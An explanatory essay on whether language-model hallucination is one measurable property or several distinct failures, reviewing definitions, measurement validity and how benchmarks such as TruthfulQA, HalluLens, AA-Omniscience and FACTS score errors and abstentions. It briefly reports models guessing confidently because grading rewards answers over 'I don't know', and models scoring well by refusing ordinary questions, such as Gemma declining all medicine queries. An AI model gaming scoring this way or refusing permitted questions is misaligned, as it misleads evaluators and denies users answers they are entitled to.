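# Is hallucination in language models one measurable property or several unrelated failures?

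## What is called hallucination, and what it would mean for it to be one thing

Hallucination usually means fluent language model output that is false, invented, or at odds with a text the model was given to work from. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text how language tends to continue. Developers publish hallucination rates for their models. Researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for scoring models, and propose remedies meant to improve the scores.

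A hallucination rate has to count something specific, but people use the word "hallucination" for at least five kinds of failure. These may be correlated, so that a model that rarely invents sources also rarely misreports a document. If they aren't, "model A hallucinates less than model B" means little until someone specifies which failure and which test. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two questionnaires measure one trait or two, and their methods apply fairly directly to benchmarks.

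### Five failures

A *falsehood* is an untrue claim, whatever caused it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

*Ignorance* means that the model lacks a fact or cannot retrieve it. The model may then abstain, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, or it may guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

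An *imitative misconception* is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. Many texts say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model trained on them may repeat the claim. The error doesn't come from a lack of text on the subject.

A *fabrication* is an invented person, source, event or detail. The rate of even this one kind of failure can vary a great deal with the subject matter. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of 270 programming prompts, includes requests that involve nonexistent software packages. Across 17 models, the fabrication rate was 94% for nonexistent packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 33% for nonexistent Java interfaces.

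*Unfaithfulness* is making a claim that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses analysts' expectations in a news article but exceeds them in the model's summary.

One response can belong to several of these kinds. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Each answer was both a falsehood and a fabrication, and presumably resulted from ignorance. Suppose instead that a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document states that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. A model that replies "Freedstadt" has both contradicted its source and made up a city.

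An answer can also be one kind of hallucination without being another. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. It might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but departs from the passage. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher on summarization might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would not.

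The five labels overlap because people assign them on different grounds. They judge falsehood by comparing a claim with the world, and unfaithfulness by comparing it with a supplied text. Ignorance and imitative misconception concern where the error came from, and fabrication concerns whether the thing named exists. Two benchmarks with different names may therefore partly count the same kind of response, and that overlap alone will make their scores agree.

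### How the word widened

In computer vision, "hallucination" at first had a mostly positive sense. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace an early use to 2000, when it meant adding plausible pixels to a low-resolution image to make it more useful. Vision researchers later used it for a system detecting objects that were not there. In machine translation it came to mean fluent output unrelated to the input sentence, and in summarization it meant material that the source document does not support, even if it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the most inclusive definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

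Most of these uses from language research presuppose a source. A chatbot answering from memory has none, and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the word spread to medicine, law and newspapers without implying a source. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations simply as plausible falsehoods. But the older senses remain in use. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 papers that define the term, up to October 2023, and found no consistent usage. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35% of the papers it audited define hallucination as confident or plausible error.

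Even the technical subcategories have changed meaning. Summarization researchers distinguished *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which can't be verified from the source but may be true. Kalai and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. A true sentence that is missing from the source document is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the older definition but not a hallucination under the newer one.

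### Measuring what nobody can observe

A school cannot directly observe how good its pupils are at arithmetic. Arithmetic skill is a *construct*, a property that one infers from measurements. If the school sets a quiz of twenty sums, the quiz is a *measure*, a procedure that assigns each pupil a number. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same vocabulary to AI evaluation and contrasts a construct with a criterion, which one can observe directly. Saying that a model is prone to hallucinate is a claim about a construct, and it needs more evidence than saying that the model got 30% of a certain set of questions wrong, which is a claim about a criterion.

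A measure is *reliable* if it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For example, the same pupils should get similar marks on a new set of similar sums. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, as when a quiz in tiny print consistently ranks pupils by eyesight. Even the reliability of hallucination benchmarks is uncertain. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as the medical benchmark Med-HALT. Some of this inconsistency may average out in a model's total score, because a model that gets one question wrong under a new wording can get another right, but it makes conclusions from single questions risky.

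*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1 they rise and fall in perfect step, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. *Rank correlation* uses only the order of the scores. If d is the difference between a pupil's places on two tests and n is the number of pupils, then, with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

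If five pupils come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on the quiz and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another test, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rank correlation suits benchmarks because the order of the models is usually comparable from one benchmark to another, though the scales seldom are.

Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Under the standard assumption that the two measures' errors are independent, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two constructs correlate at 0.9 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.54. A weak correlation between two benchmarks may therefore mean only that the benchmarks are noisy.

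Now suppose the school also watches its pupils give change at a shop till. If the quiz and the till both depend on arithmetic, the same pupils should do well at both. Agreement between measures meant to capture the same construct is called *convergent validity*. The quiz should agree less with a vocabulary test than with the till, because the vocabulary test measures a different construct. This is called *discriminant validity*. If the quiz agrees with the vocabulary test just as closely, something other than arithmetic is probably producing the agreement. It might be a *method effect*, which is agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring rule, since both are written tests. Or some pupils might do better at nearly everything. Language models show the same pattern, and *general ability* here means the single statistical dimension on which strong models beat weak ones across most benchmarks.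 The multitrait-multimethod procedure, which measures several constructs by several methods each, helps to separate method effects from agreement that comes from a shared construct.

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people rate chatbot output on five dimensions, including factual accuracy and the reliability of sources. Responses to the ten items were consistent with one another (an internal consistency of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum), and correlations between the dimensions ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. But the ratings measure how reliable the output seemed to readers, and nobody checked whether it was right. A reader annoyed by one answer may also mark it down on every dimension, which would raise the correlations.

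### Three claims that sound alike

"Hallucination is one thing" can mean that the failures called hallucination share a cause, that they rise and fall together across models, or that they share a name. They obviously share a name, but that proves nothing about models. The other two claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

Kalai and colleagues give the leading account of a shared cause. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, they connect generating statements to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let *err* be the rate at which the model generates errors, and *err_iiv* the rate at which the same model, turned into a judge of validity, misjudges. They prove that

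err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can judge an unseen one, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training then leaves the habit of guessing in place, because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

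Even if all of this is right, a model with many failures of one kind need not have many of another. If every developer trains against the same grading scheme, the pressure to guess is the same everywhere and cannot explain why one model does worse than another. Similarly, an exam that gives no credit for blanks leads all the students to guess, but those who guess badly in history need not guess badly in chemistry. The account also allows for different local causes of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word was in the prompt and no arbitrary fact was missing. Better handling of letters would fix that error but would not supply missing facts such as people's birthdays.

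The inference also fails in the other direction. Larger and better-trained models may know more facts and also read documents more carefully. Two failures with separate causes would then become less frequent together, and the correlation would come from general ability. If developers differ in how strongly they train models to abstain, that difference would be a candidate for a common property, though it would probably affect ignorance and fabrication more than misconceptions that a model treats as settled fact.

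### Properties and composites

A property can also be one thing because it summarises several measures, even if those measures correlate weakly. Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, illustrate this with the Apgar score, which doctors give newborns by assessing breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. The score is useful whether or not the five correlate across babies, because its purpose is to summarise the baby's condition. General intelligence, as psychometricians usually conceive it, is instead supposed to *cause* performance on tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory, so the tests should correlate. Specialists call composite measures like the Apgar score formative, and measures of a common cause reflective.

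If benchmarks for the five failures turn out to be nearly unrelated, that counts against a hallucination-proneness that drives them all, but not against a deliberately constructed hallucination index like the Apgar score. Even the evidence against a shared cause would be inconclusive, because one cause can produce weakly correlated effects. Newborns in withdrawal from drugs taken during pregnancy have one condition, but *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* notes that their symptoms vary so much from infant to infant that the items on the usual scales correlate poorly. Weak correlations therefore refute only the simple version of the causal claim, in which one property drives every indicator strongly and in the same way.

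Someone must choose the parts and weights of a composite, and that choice can determine the ranking. Blotenberg and colleagues cite comparisons of German hospitals in which changing the indicators moved some hospitals from the top half of the table to the bottom half. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a paper in the philosophy of science, discusses total cholesterol, which adds together two components with different effects on heart disease. A rise in the total therefore does not show whether the patient is worse off. A hallucination index would have the same problem if the failures it combined differed in the harm they do.

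### One definition for all of them

Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion with a single definition of hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, in a form that the user can observe. To apply it, an evaluator must specify three things. The *reference world* W determines what counts as true, and may be a document, a database, the rules and position of a chess game, or the real world. The *view* V is the part of that world available to the model. The *conflict policy* P determines which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into separate claims and marks each as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

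The scheme fits the earlier examples. For the revenue summary, W is the article, the model sees all of it, and the policy is that the article overrides outside knowledge. For the Nobel Prize question, W is the record of winners, and the model sees none of it. In the Sherlock Holmes example, the two researchers were disagreeing about W, since the reply is false if W is the passage and true if W is the real world.

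The formal definition fits some cases less well. Read literally, it excludes many of the extrinsic hallucinations in the older literature, because a summary that adds an uncheckable detail makes a claim whose truth is unknown, not one that is false. Such cases count only if the evaluator decides to score unsupported claims as false. And although any false claim meets the definition, Liu and colleagues set aside as "incentive or reward errors" the cases in which a model is uncertain but has been trained to sound confident. Kalai and colleagues put much the same cases at the centre of the problem.

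Even if researchers shared a definition of hallucination, that would not make it a single quantity. "Late" means after the agreed time, and this definition covers trains, rent and library books once the agreed time is specified for each. We would still have to check whether people who pay their rent late also return their books late. Liu and colleagues accept this point, writing that a model might improve on faithful summarization and get worse on factual accuracy "because these measure different things".

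Much the same team then built a benchmark on the definition. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in simple grid-based worlds, in chess, and on records of work at a computer terminal. Its categories include perceptual items (reading off something visible), causal items (predicting the result of an action), memory items, and uncertainty items, where the right response may be that the evidence does not settle the matter. These categories differ from the five failures above. They are closest to unfaithfulness, because the evidence is mostly in the prompt, but they also include abstention.

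Liu and colleagues take the uneven failure rates as a sign of "qualitatively distinct failure modes". Uneven averages are weak evidence for that, because one test can be harder than another and still rank the models in the same order. A change in ranking is stronger evidence. In chess, with extended reasoning switched on, the ranking of two models reversed between causal and memory items. GPT-5.4-mini failed 13% of causal items and 75% of memory items, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed 48% and 2.1%.

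The published rates can also be used to check whether models that fail more perceptual items also fail more uncertainty items. Under one definition and with largely the same models, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is about 0.83 in the terminal tasks and about 0.42 in the grid worlds. Both figures are weak evidence. In the terminal tasks, the reasoning models had up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of output and the others had 256, which would push the rates for every category in the same direction. In the grid worlds, all but one of the fifteen model configurations failed fewer than 6% of the uncertainty items, so tiny differences determine the ranking. With fifteen configurations, a correlation of 0.42 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8.

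### What would count as evidence

Whether hallucination is one property or several unrelated failures should affect how well detectors and remedies carry over between failures, as well as how benchmarks correlate. A detector, which flags individual responses as hallucinated, should carry over from one failure to another if both leave the same trace. A remedy should carry over if it acts on a common cause. For instance, Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether rephrasing the question produces the right answer, a distinction that would matter little if all errors responded alike.

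| Evidence | One construct | Related constructs | Unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for different failures, allowing for noise | Agree almost as well as two benchmarks for the same failure | Agree, but clearly less than benchmarks for the same failure | Agree only through shared format or general ability |
| After removing general ability | Most of the agreement remains | Some remains, perhaps only between certain failures | Almost nothing remains |
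| Detector built for one failure | Works about as well on the others | Works on some, with losses | Does no better than chance on the others |
| Remedy for one failure | Lowers all of them | Lowers the neighbouring ones | Leaves the others alone, or makes them worse |

The right column may differ from row to row. Two failures could produce the same internal signal in a model, so that one detector catches both, and still have unrelated rates across models because developers train against them separately. A remedy can also help with two failures for different reasons, as when a supplied document both fills a gap in knowledge and corrects a popular mistake. The middle column includes quite different cases. It would be right if all five failures were loosely connected, and also if ignorance and fabrication were nearly one construct while imitative misconceptions were separate.

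## What each hallucination benchmark scores

The failure a benchmark counts depends on its questions and scoring rule, especially how the rule treats "I don't know", and is hard to tell from the benchmark's name. One benchmark can score "I don't know" as correct, another as neutral and a third as a failure.

### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, the best-known test of imitative misconceptions, consists of questions that invite a common false belief, such as what happens if you wake a sleepwalker. It has two formats. In one, the model writes an answer and a judge model, originally a version of GPT-3, decides whether the answer is true. The other is multiple choice, and most papers use a variant of it called MC1. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option, instead of asking it to choose one, and counts the question as right if the true option has the highest probability.

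For an option made up of the words w₁ to wₙ, the score is

log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ),

where each probability is conditional on the question and the preceding words. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra words can only lower the score. Five words at a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 3%. Ten words at 0.6 each have a joint probability of only 0.6%, so the longer option loses even though the model finds each of its words more likely. Length and style can therefore decide the result as well as truth.

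Bang, Ji and colleagues (*HalluLens*, 2025) ran MC1 on Llama-3.1-405B and examined the questions it failed by having it write out full answers. They concluded that more than 200 of the failures, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. One question asks what visionaries in California took to get all their ideas. The model correctly wrote that this probably refers to a stereotype about LSD, but the answer key requires a statement that the ideas came from different sources. Parts of the key are also doubtful or out of date. One listed answer is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was wrong while Thailand had decriminalised it. For some questions the key also accepts "I have no comment", so a model can appear truthful without answering.

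### Does TruthfulQA test hallucination at all?

Bang and colleagues' more basic objection is that imitative misconceptions are usually not hallucinations. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt, and factuality as agreement with the world. An imitative misconception is usually consistent with the training data, so they would count it only as a factual error. The same applies to outdated answers. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is factually wrong after the 2024 Games but is not a hallucination.

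Whether TruthfulQA measures hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined. If hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues hold, then many of the false answers it elicits qualify. The remaining objection is that these errors have a different cause, because they come from false statements in the training data and not from gaps in it. That is a good reason to treat imitative misconceptions separately from ignorance and fabrication until someone has compared the scores.

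The distinction is also hard to apply, even within HalluLens. Outsiders generally can't search a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. If a model repeats a wrong date from a web forum in its training data, the error isn't a hallucination by their definition, but their test counts it as one because it contradicts Wikipedia. They also report that their short-question test ranks models much as SimpleQA does, which they class as a factuality benchmark. So for short questions, the distinction seems to make little difference to the ranking.

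Their error analysis is a stronger objection to TruthfulQA than their definition is, because a test that marks so many defensible answers wrong is a poor measure of factuality too. But the analysis covers only one model and compares two different tasks. A model may state the truth when it writes freely and still assign a higher probability to a false option on a fixed list. If so, the two formats of TruthfulQA measure partly different things, which is a method effect within a single benchmark. It seems reasonable to treat TruthfulQA as a noisy measure of imitative misconceptions. That noise could help explain a weak correlation with another measure.

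### Recalling facts

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with one checkable answer. A grader model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. An incorrect response is a falsehood, usually a guess made when the model lacks the relevant information.

HalluLens includes a similar test, PreciseWikiQA. For each run, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Bang and colleagues report how often the tested model declines, how often it is wrong when it doesn't decline, and how often it is right. They call declining a "false refusal" because they assume that any model trained on Wikipedia should know the answer. But a model may be unable to retrieve an obscure detail from a page it was trained on, and in that case declining is arguably the best thing it can do.

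*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers harder material, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so scores partly depend on how well models follow that instruction.

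The fourth test of recall is FACTS Parametric, part of a suite called FACTS. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built it from 2,104 questions that reflect what many users ask about and that Wikipedia can answer. They kept only questions that five strong open-weight (publicly downloadable) models had all failed. Jackson and colleagues also filtered their questions for difficulty, so error rates on such tests don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

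### Things that do not exist

Fabrication is easiest to detect when there is nothing true to say about the subject. NonExistentRefusal, another part of HalluLens, consists of requests for information about things that Bang and colleagues made up. They created 8,000 invented names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, then searched the web to make sure that none existed. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of responses in which the model treats the thing as real. Averaged over the two sets of names, it ranged from 7% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86% for Mistral-7B.

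A model can get a perfect score on the HalluLens test of invented names by declining every question. The Gemma models, for example, did well on invented medicines because they refused to discuss medicines, real or not. The problem seems to be general. Across the 13 models in HalluLens, those that declined ordinary answerable questions most often also tended to accept the fewest invented names, with a rank correlation of about 0.82 in the published figures. A low false acceptance rate may therefore reflect a general readiness to decline more than an ability to tell real things from invented ones.

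### Supplied documents, searches and images

FACTS Grounding is a test of unfaithfulness. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models then check the response, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. Cheng and colleagues also fail responses that avoid the request. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, "the company faced challenges" is faithful to the report but useless. The final score therefore combines unfaithfulness with unhelpfulness. The judges are also fairly weak. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters, their F1 scores for identifying unsupported responses were only about 0.46 and 0.50. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that deserve the flag with the share of bad responses that the judge catches, and its maximum is 1.)

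To test answers about supplied text, HalluLens uses existing benchmarks. One of them, FaithEval, has about 4,900 problems in which the passage lacks the answer, contradicts itself, or contradicts well-known facts. In the last group, the response scored as correct is false, so a model that gives the true answer fails. Relying more on what it knows could therefore improve a model's score on TruthfulQA and lower its score on these problems.

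FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that the model answers with the help of a search engine, the same one for every model. Many need several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, so a wrong total could come from a failed search, a misread page or bad arithmetic. FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. A response passes only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts neither the image, the reference facts nor common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, 46.9%, although 41% of its responses contained a contradiction. GPT-5 mini contradicted the evidence less often, in 35% of its responses, but its pass rate was 41.5% because it left out essential facts more often. The leaderboard averages the scores on the four FACTS tasks into one score.

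### Long answers

If a single false statement fails a whole response, longer responses fail more often. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, a response of five statements has a 23% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a response of twenty has a 64% chance. HaluEval 2.0, a set of questions from biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge, measures both the average share of false statements in a response and the share of responses with at least one. Two models can have the same rate on the first measure and very different rates on the second because one writes longer responses.

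Scoring only the share of true statements has the opposite problem, since it favours short answers. Bang and colleagues therefore combine that share (precision) with a measure of how many supported claims the response contains, up to 32, in LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama-3.3-70B (65% against 52%) but a slightly lower combined score (58.5 against 60.0).

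The original HaluEval shares little with HaluEval 2.0 except the name. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can detect hallucinations already present in the samples it is given. A model that detects hallucinations well can still produce them, so HaluEval scores are weak evidence about any of the five failures.

### Sorting errors by their origin

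Most of these benchmarks put every wrong answer in one class. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, sorts errors into three classes by how they probably relate to the training data. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data but the model recalled it wrongly. In a Type B error, the data contained the wrong claim, or the model took a claim out of context. A Type C error is a fabrication with no basis in the data. These classes roughly correspond to failed retrieval, imitative misconception and invention. Bang and colleagues would not count most Type B errors as hallucinations. The three classes are more useful than a single error rate for testing whether hallucination is one property, but assigning them requires a searchable training corpus.

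Robertson and colleagues divide errors into two kinds without needing training data. They ask a model for a short overview of a person or thing, including three specific facts. If the overview doesn't resemble the Wikipedia description, they record that the model has the wrong subject. If it does, they check the three facts. Describing the wrong subject is presumably closer to fabrication, and getting a fact wrong is closer to ordinary ignorance of details.

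The benchmarks differ most in how they treat a model that declines to answer.

| Benchmark | Item | What counts as failure | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, generated | Question inviting a misconception | False answer | Sometimes counts as correct |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | The same, with options | True option not ranked first | Usually impossible |
| SimpleQA | Short factual question | Wrong answer | Separate category |
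| PreciseWikiQA | Short question from Wikipedia | Wrong answer | Counts as a false refusal |
| AA-Omniscience | Specialist factual question | Wrong answer | Zero points; lowers the hallucination rate |
| NonExistentRefusal | Request about an invented thing | Treating it as real | The right response |
| HaluEval 2.0 | Open question | False statement | Not measured |
| FACTS Parametric, Search | Factual question | Any response except a correct one | Failure |
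| FACTS Grounding | Document and request | Unsupported claim, or avoiding the request | Failure |
| FACTS Multimodal | Question about an image | Contradiction, or a missing essential fact | Failure |

### Several rates from one set of answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, with N = c + p + i + a. An evaluator can then report:

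- accuracy = c / N
- wrong answers per question = i / N
- wrong answers per attempt = i / (c + p + i)
- AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- AA-Omniscience index = 100 · (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Because this excludes correct answers, the rate is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

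In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of 61%) and Haiku about 22% (26% of 84%). If we ignore partial answers, GPT-5 attempted about 88% of the questions (39 + 49) and Haiku about 38% (16 + 22), so about 56% of GPT-5's attempts and 58% of Haiku's were wrong.

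| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong per question | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong per attempt, ignoring partial answers | 56% | 58% |
| Index | −10 | −6 |

Haiku looks more than twice as good as GPT-5 per question but slightly worse per attempt. The gap per attempt is only two points, so rounding alone could erase it, and so could the way partial answers are counted. The lowest attempt rate that Jackson and colleagues found in any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%, so the 42% almost certainly belongs to Haiku and includes about 4% partial answers. If those count as attempts, Haiku's error rate per attempt falls to about 52%, which is probably below GPT-5's. Either way, the large difference per question nearly disappears per attempt.

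The ranking reverses more clearly on FACTS Parametric, where GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 declined 2%. GPT-5 mini answered fewer of all questions wrongly (about 16%, against about 41% for o3), but a larger share of its attempts were wrong (50%, against 42%). GPT-5 mini is therefore the better choice for someone who wants few false statements overall, while o3 is better for someone who cares more about how reliable an answer is once given.

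The index also depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, which is currently equal to the reward for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, reversing their current order. With the full penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

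### Current AA-Omniscience scores

Artificial Analysis moved its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark to version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on v1.1 at its maximum effort setting, with 79% accuracy and an index (now called the Net Score) of 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, and its hallucination rate is the share of that 21% that it answered wrongly, which must be around 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

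Two other models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. In an earlier snapshot of version 1, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest at 1%. To score that low, a model must abstain or give partial answers on nearly every question it can't answer correctly, which is a kind of reliability but doesn't require much knowledge.

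A large rise in the hallucination rate can also reflect only a small rise in wrong answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy on version 1 was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and that its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to about 23.8% of all questions, or fewer than two more per hundred. Correct answers rose by the same amount, so the index stayed level. Claude Opus 5 followed a similar pattern. It gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over its predecessor while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

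Even specialist reporting confuses the denominators. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination, which add up to more than 100%. The benchmark itself divides incorrect answers by all responses that weren't correct. By that definition, the model answered 88% of the remaining 46% incorrectly, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the index of 13 that the article reports.

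### How denominators create and hide correlations

Correct answers, partial answers, wrong answers and abstentions must add up to 100%. If models never abstain or give partial answers, the share of wrong answers equals one minus accuracy, so the two correlate at exactly −1 across any set of models. Because this correlation follows from arithmetic, it isn't evidence about whether knowing more makes a model less likely to guess. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience isn't tied to accuracy in this way, but it would be 100% for every model that always guesses, so across those models it couldn't correlate with anything.

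Two error rates can also move together just because they have the same denominator. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong dates and 30 wrong names, but the first attempts 200 questions and the second only 100, because it declines many that it would have got right. The first model's error rates per attempt are 10% for dates and 15% for names. The second model's are 20% and 30%, twice as high, even though it made the same number of each kind of error.

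Two error rates with the same denominator can be correlated even if the errors are unrelated. Let x and y be two error counts and z the number of attempts, so that the log rates are log x − log z and log y − log z. If x, y and z are independent and their logarithms have equal variance, the covariance of the log rates is the variance of log z, and each log rate has twice that variance, so the correlation is 0.5. Real error counts do depend on the number of attempts, so the correlation for an actual benchmark could be quite different.

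The choice of denominator can also hide a correlation. HalluLens tests the same 13 models for wrong answers on PreciseWikiQA and for false acceptance of invented things. In the published figures, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.84 if we count wrong answers per question, 0.86 if we use the AA-Omniscience formula, and only 0.62 if we count them per attempt. Dividing by attempts removes much of the effect of how readily a model declines, and declining readily seems to help most with invented names. The per-question figure alone would be good evidence for a common property, but the same responses give much weaker evidence when scored per attempt.

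Comparing a hallucination score with a general score requires similar care, because the general score may already include hallucination. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of nine evaluations, gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that hallucinates less will therefore score higher on the index even if nothing else changes. The 2025 version of the index did not include AA-Omniscience, so it is better for checking whether capable models hallucinate less.

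One remedy is to control for the parts that scores share. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 79 models for imagination and hallucination on the same responses. Some of the scores drew on the same signals, so for each pair that did, they converted the scores to ranks, used regression to remove what the shared signals could predict, and correlated what was left. They accepted a correlation only if it remained after this step and a similar control for general capability. Applying the method to question-answering benchmarks would require separate counts of correct, partial, wrong and declined answers for every model. Artificial Analysis publishes rates that give the shares of correct and wrong answers, but not the split between partial and declined answers.

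## Do hallucination benchmarks rank models the same way?

Tests of factual recall rank models in much the same order. These rankings seem to agree less with rankings from tests of other kinds of hallucination, but most of the published figures come from small samples of models or from tests that also differ in format.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. A researcher chooses several traits and several methods, gives the same people a test for each combination of trait and method, and correlates the scores from every pair of tests. To apply this to hallucination, a researcher would treat types of failure as the traits and test formats as the methods, and would test language models instead of people.

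Suppose a researcher tests many models for fabrication and for unfaithfulness, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that a judge model marks. These four tests have six pairwise correlations. The table shows invented results.

| | Fabrication, multiple choice | Unfaithfulness, multiple choice | Fabrication, written | Unfaithfulness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
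| Unfaithfulness, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Fabrication, written | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Unfaithfulness, written | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, or how closely each test agrees with a repeat of itself. The other six fall into three pairs:

- 0.60 and 0.55 are correlations between tests of the same failure in different formats. They should be well above zero, or the tests lack convergent validity.
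- 0.15 and 0.20 are correlations between tests that share neither a failure nor a format. 0.60 and 0.55 must exceed them, or the tests do not tell the two failures apart.
- 0.35 and 0.40 are correlations between tests of different failures in the same format. 0.60 and 0.55 should exceed these too. Otherwise the format affects the ranking more than the failure does.

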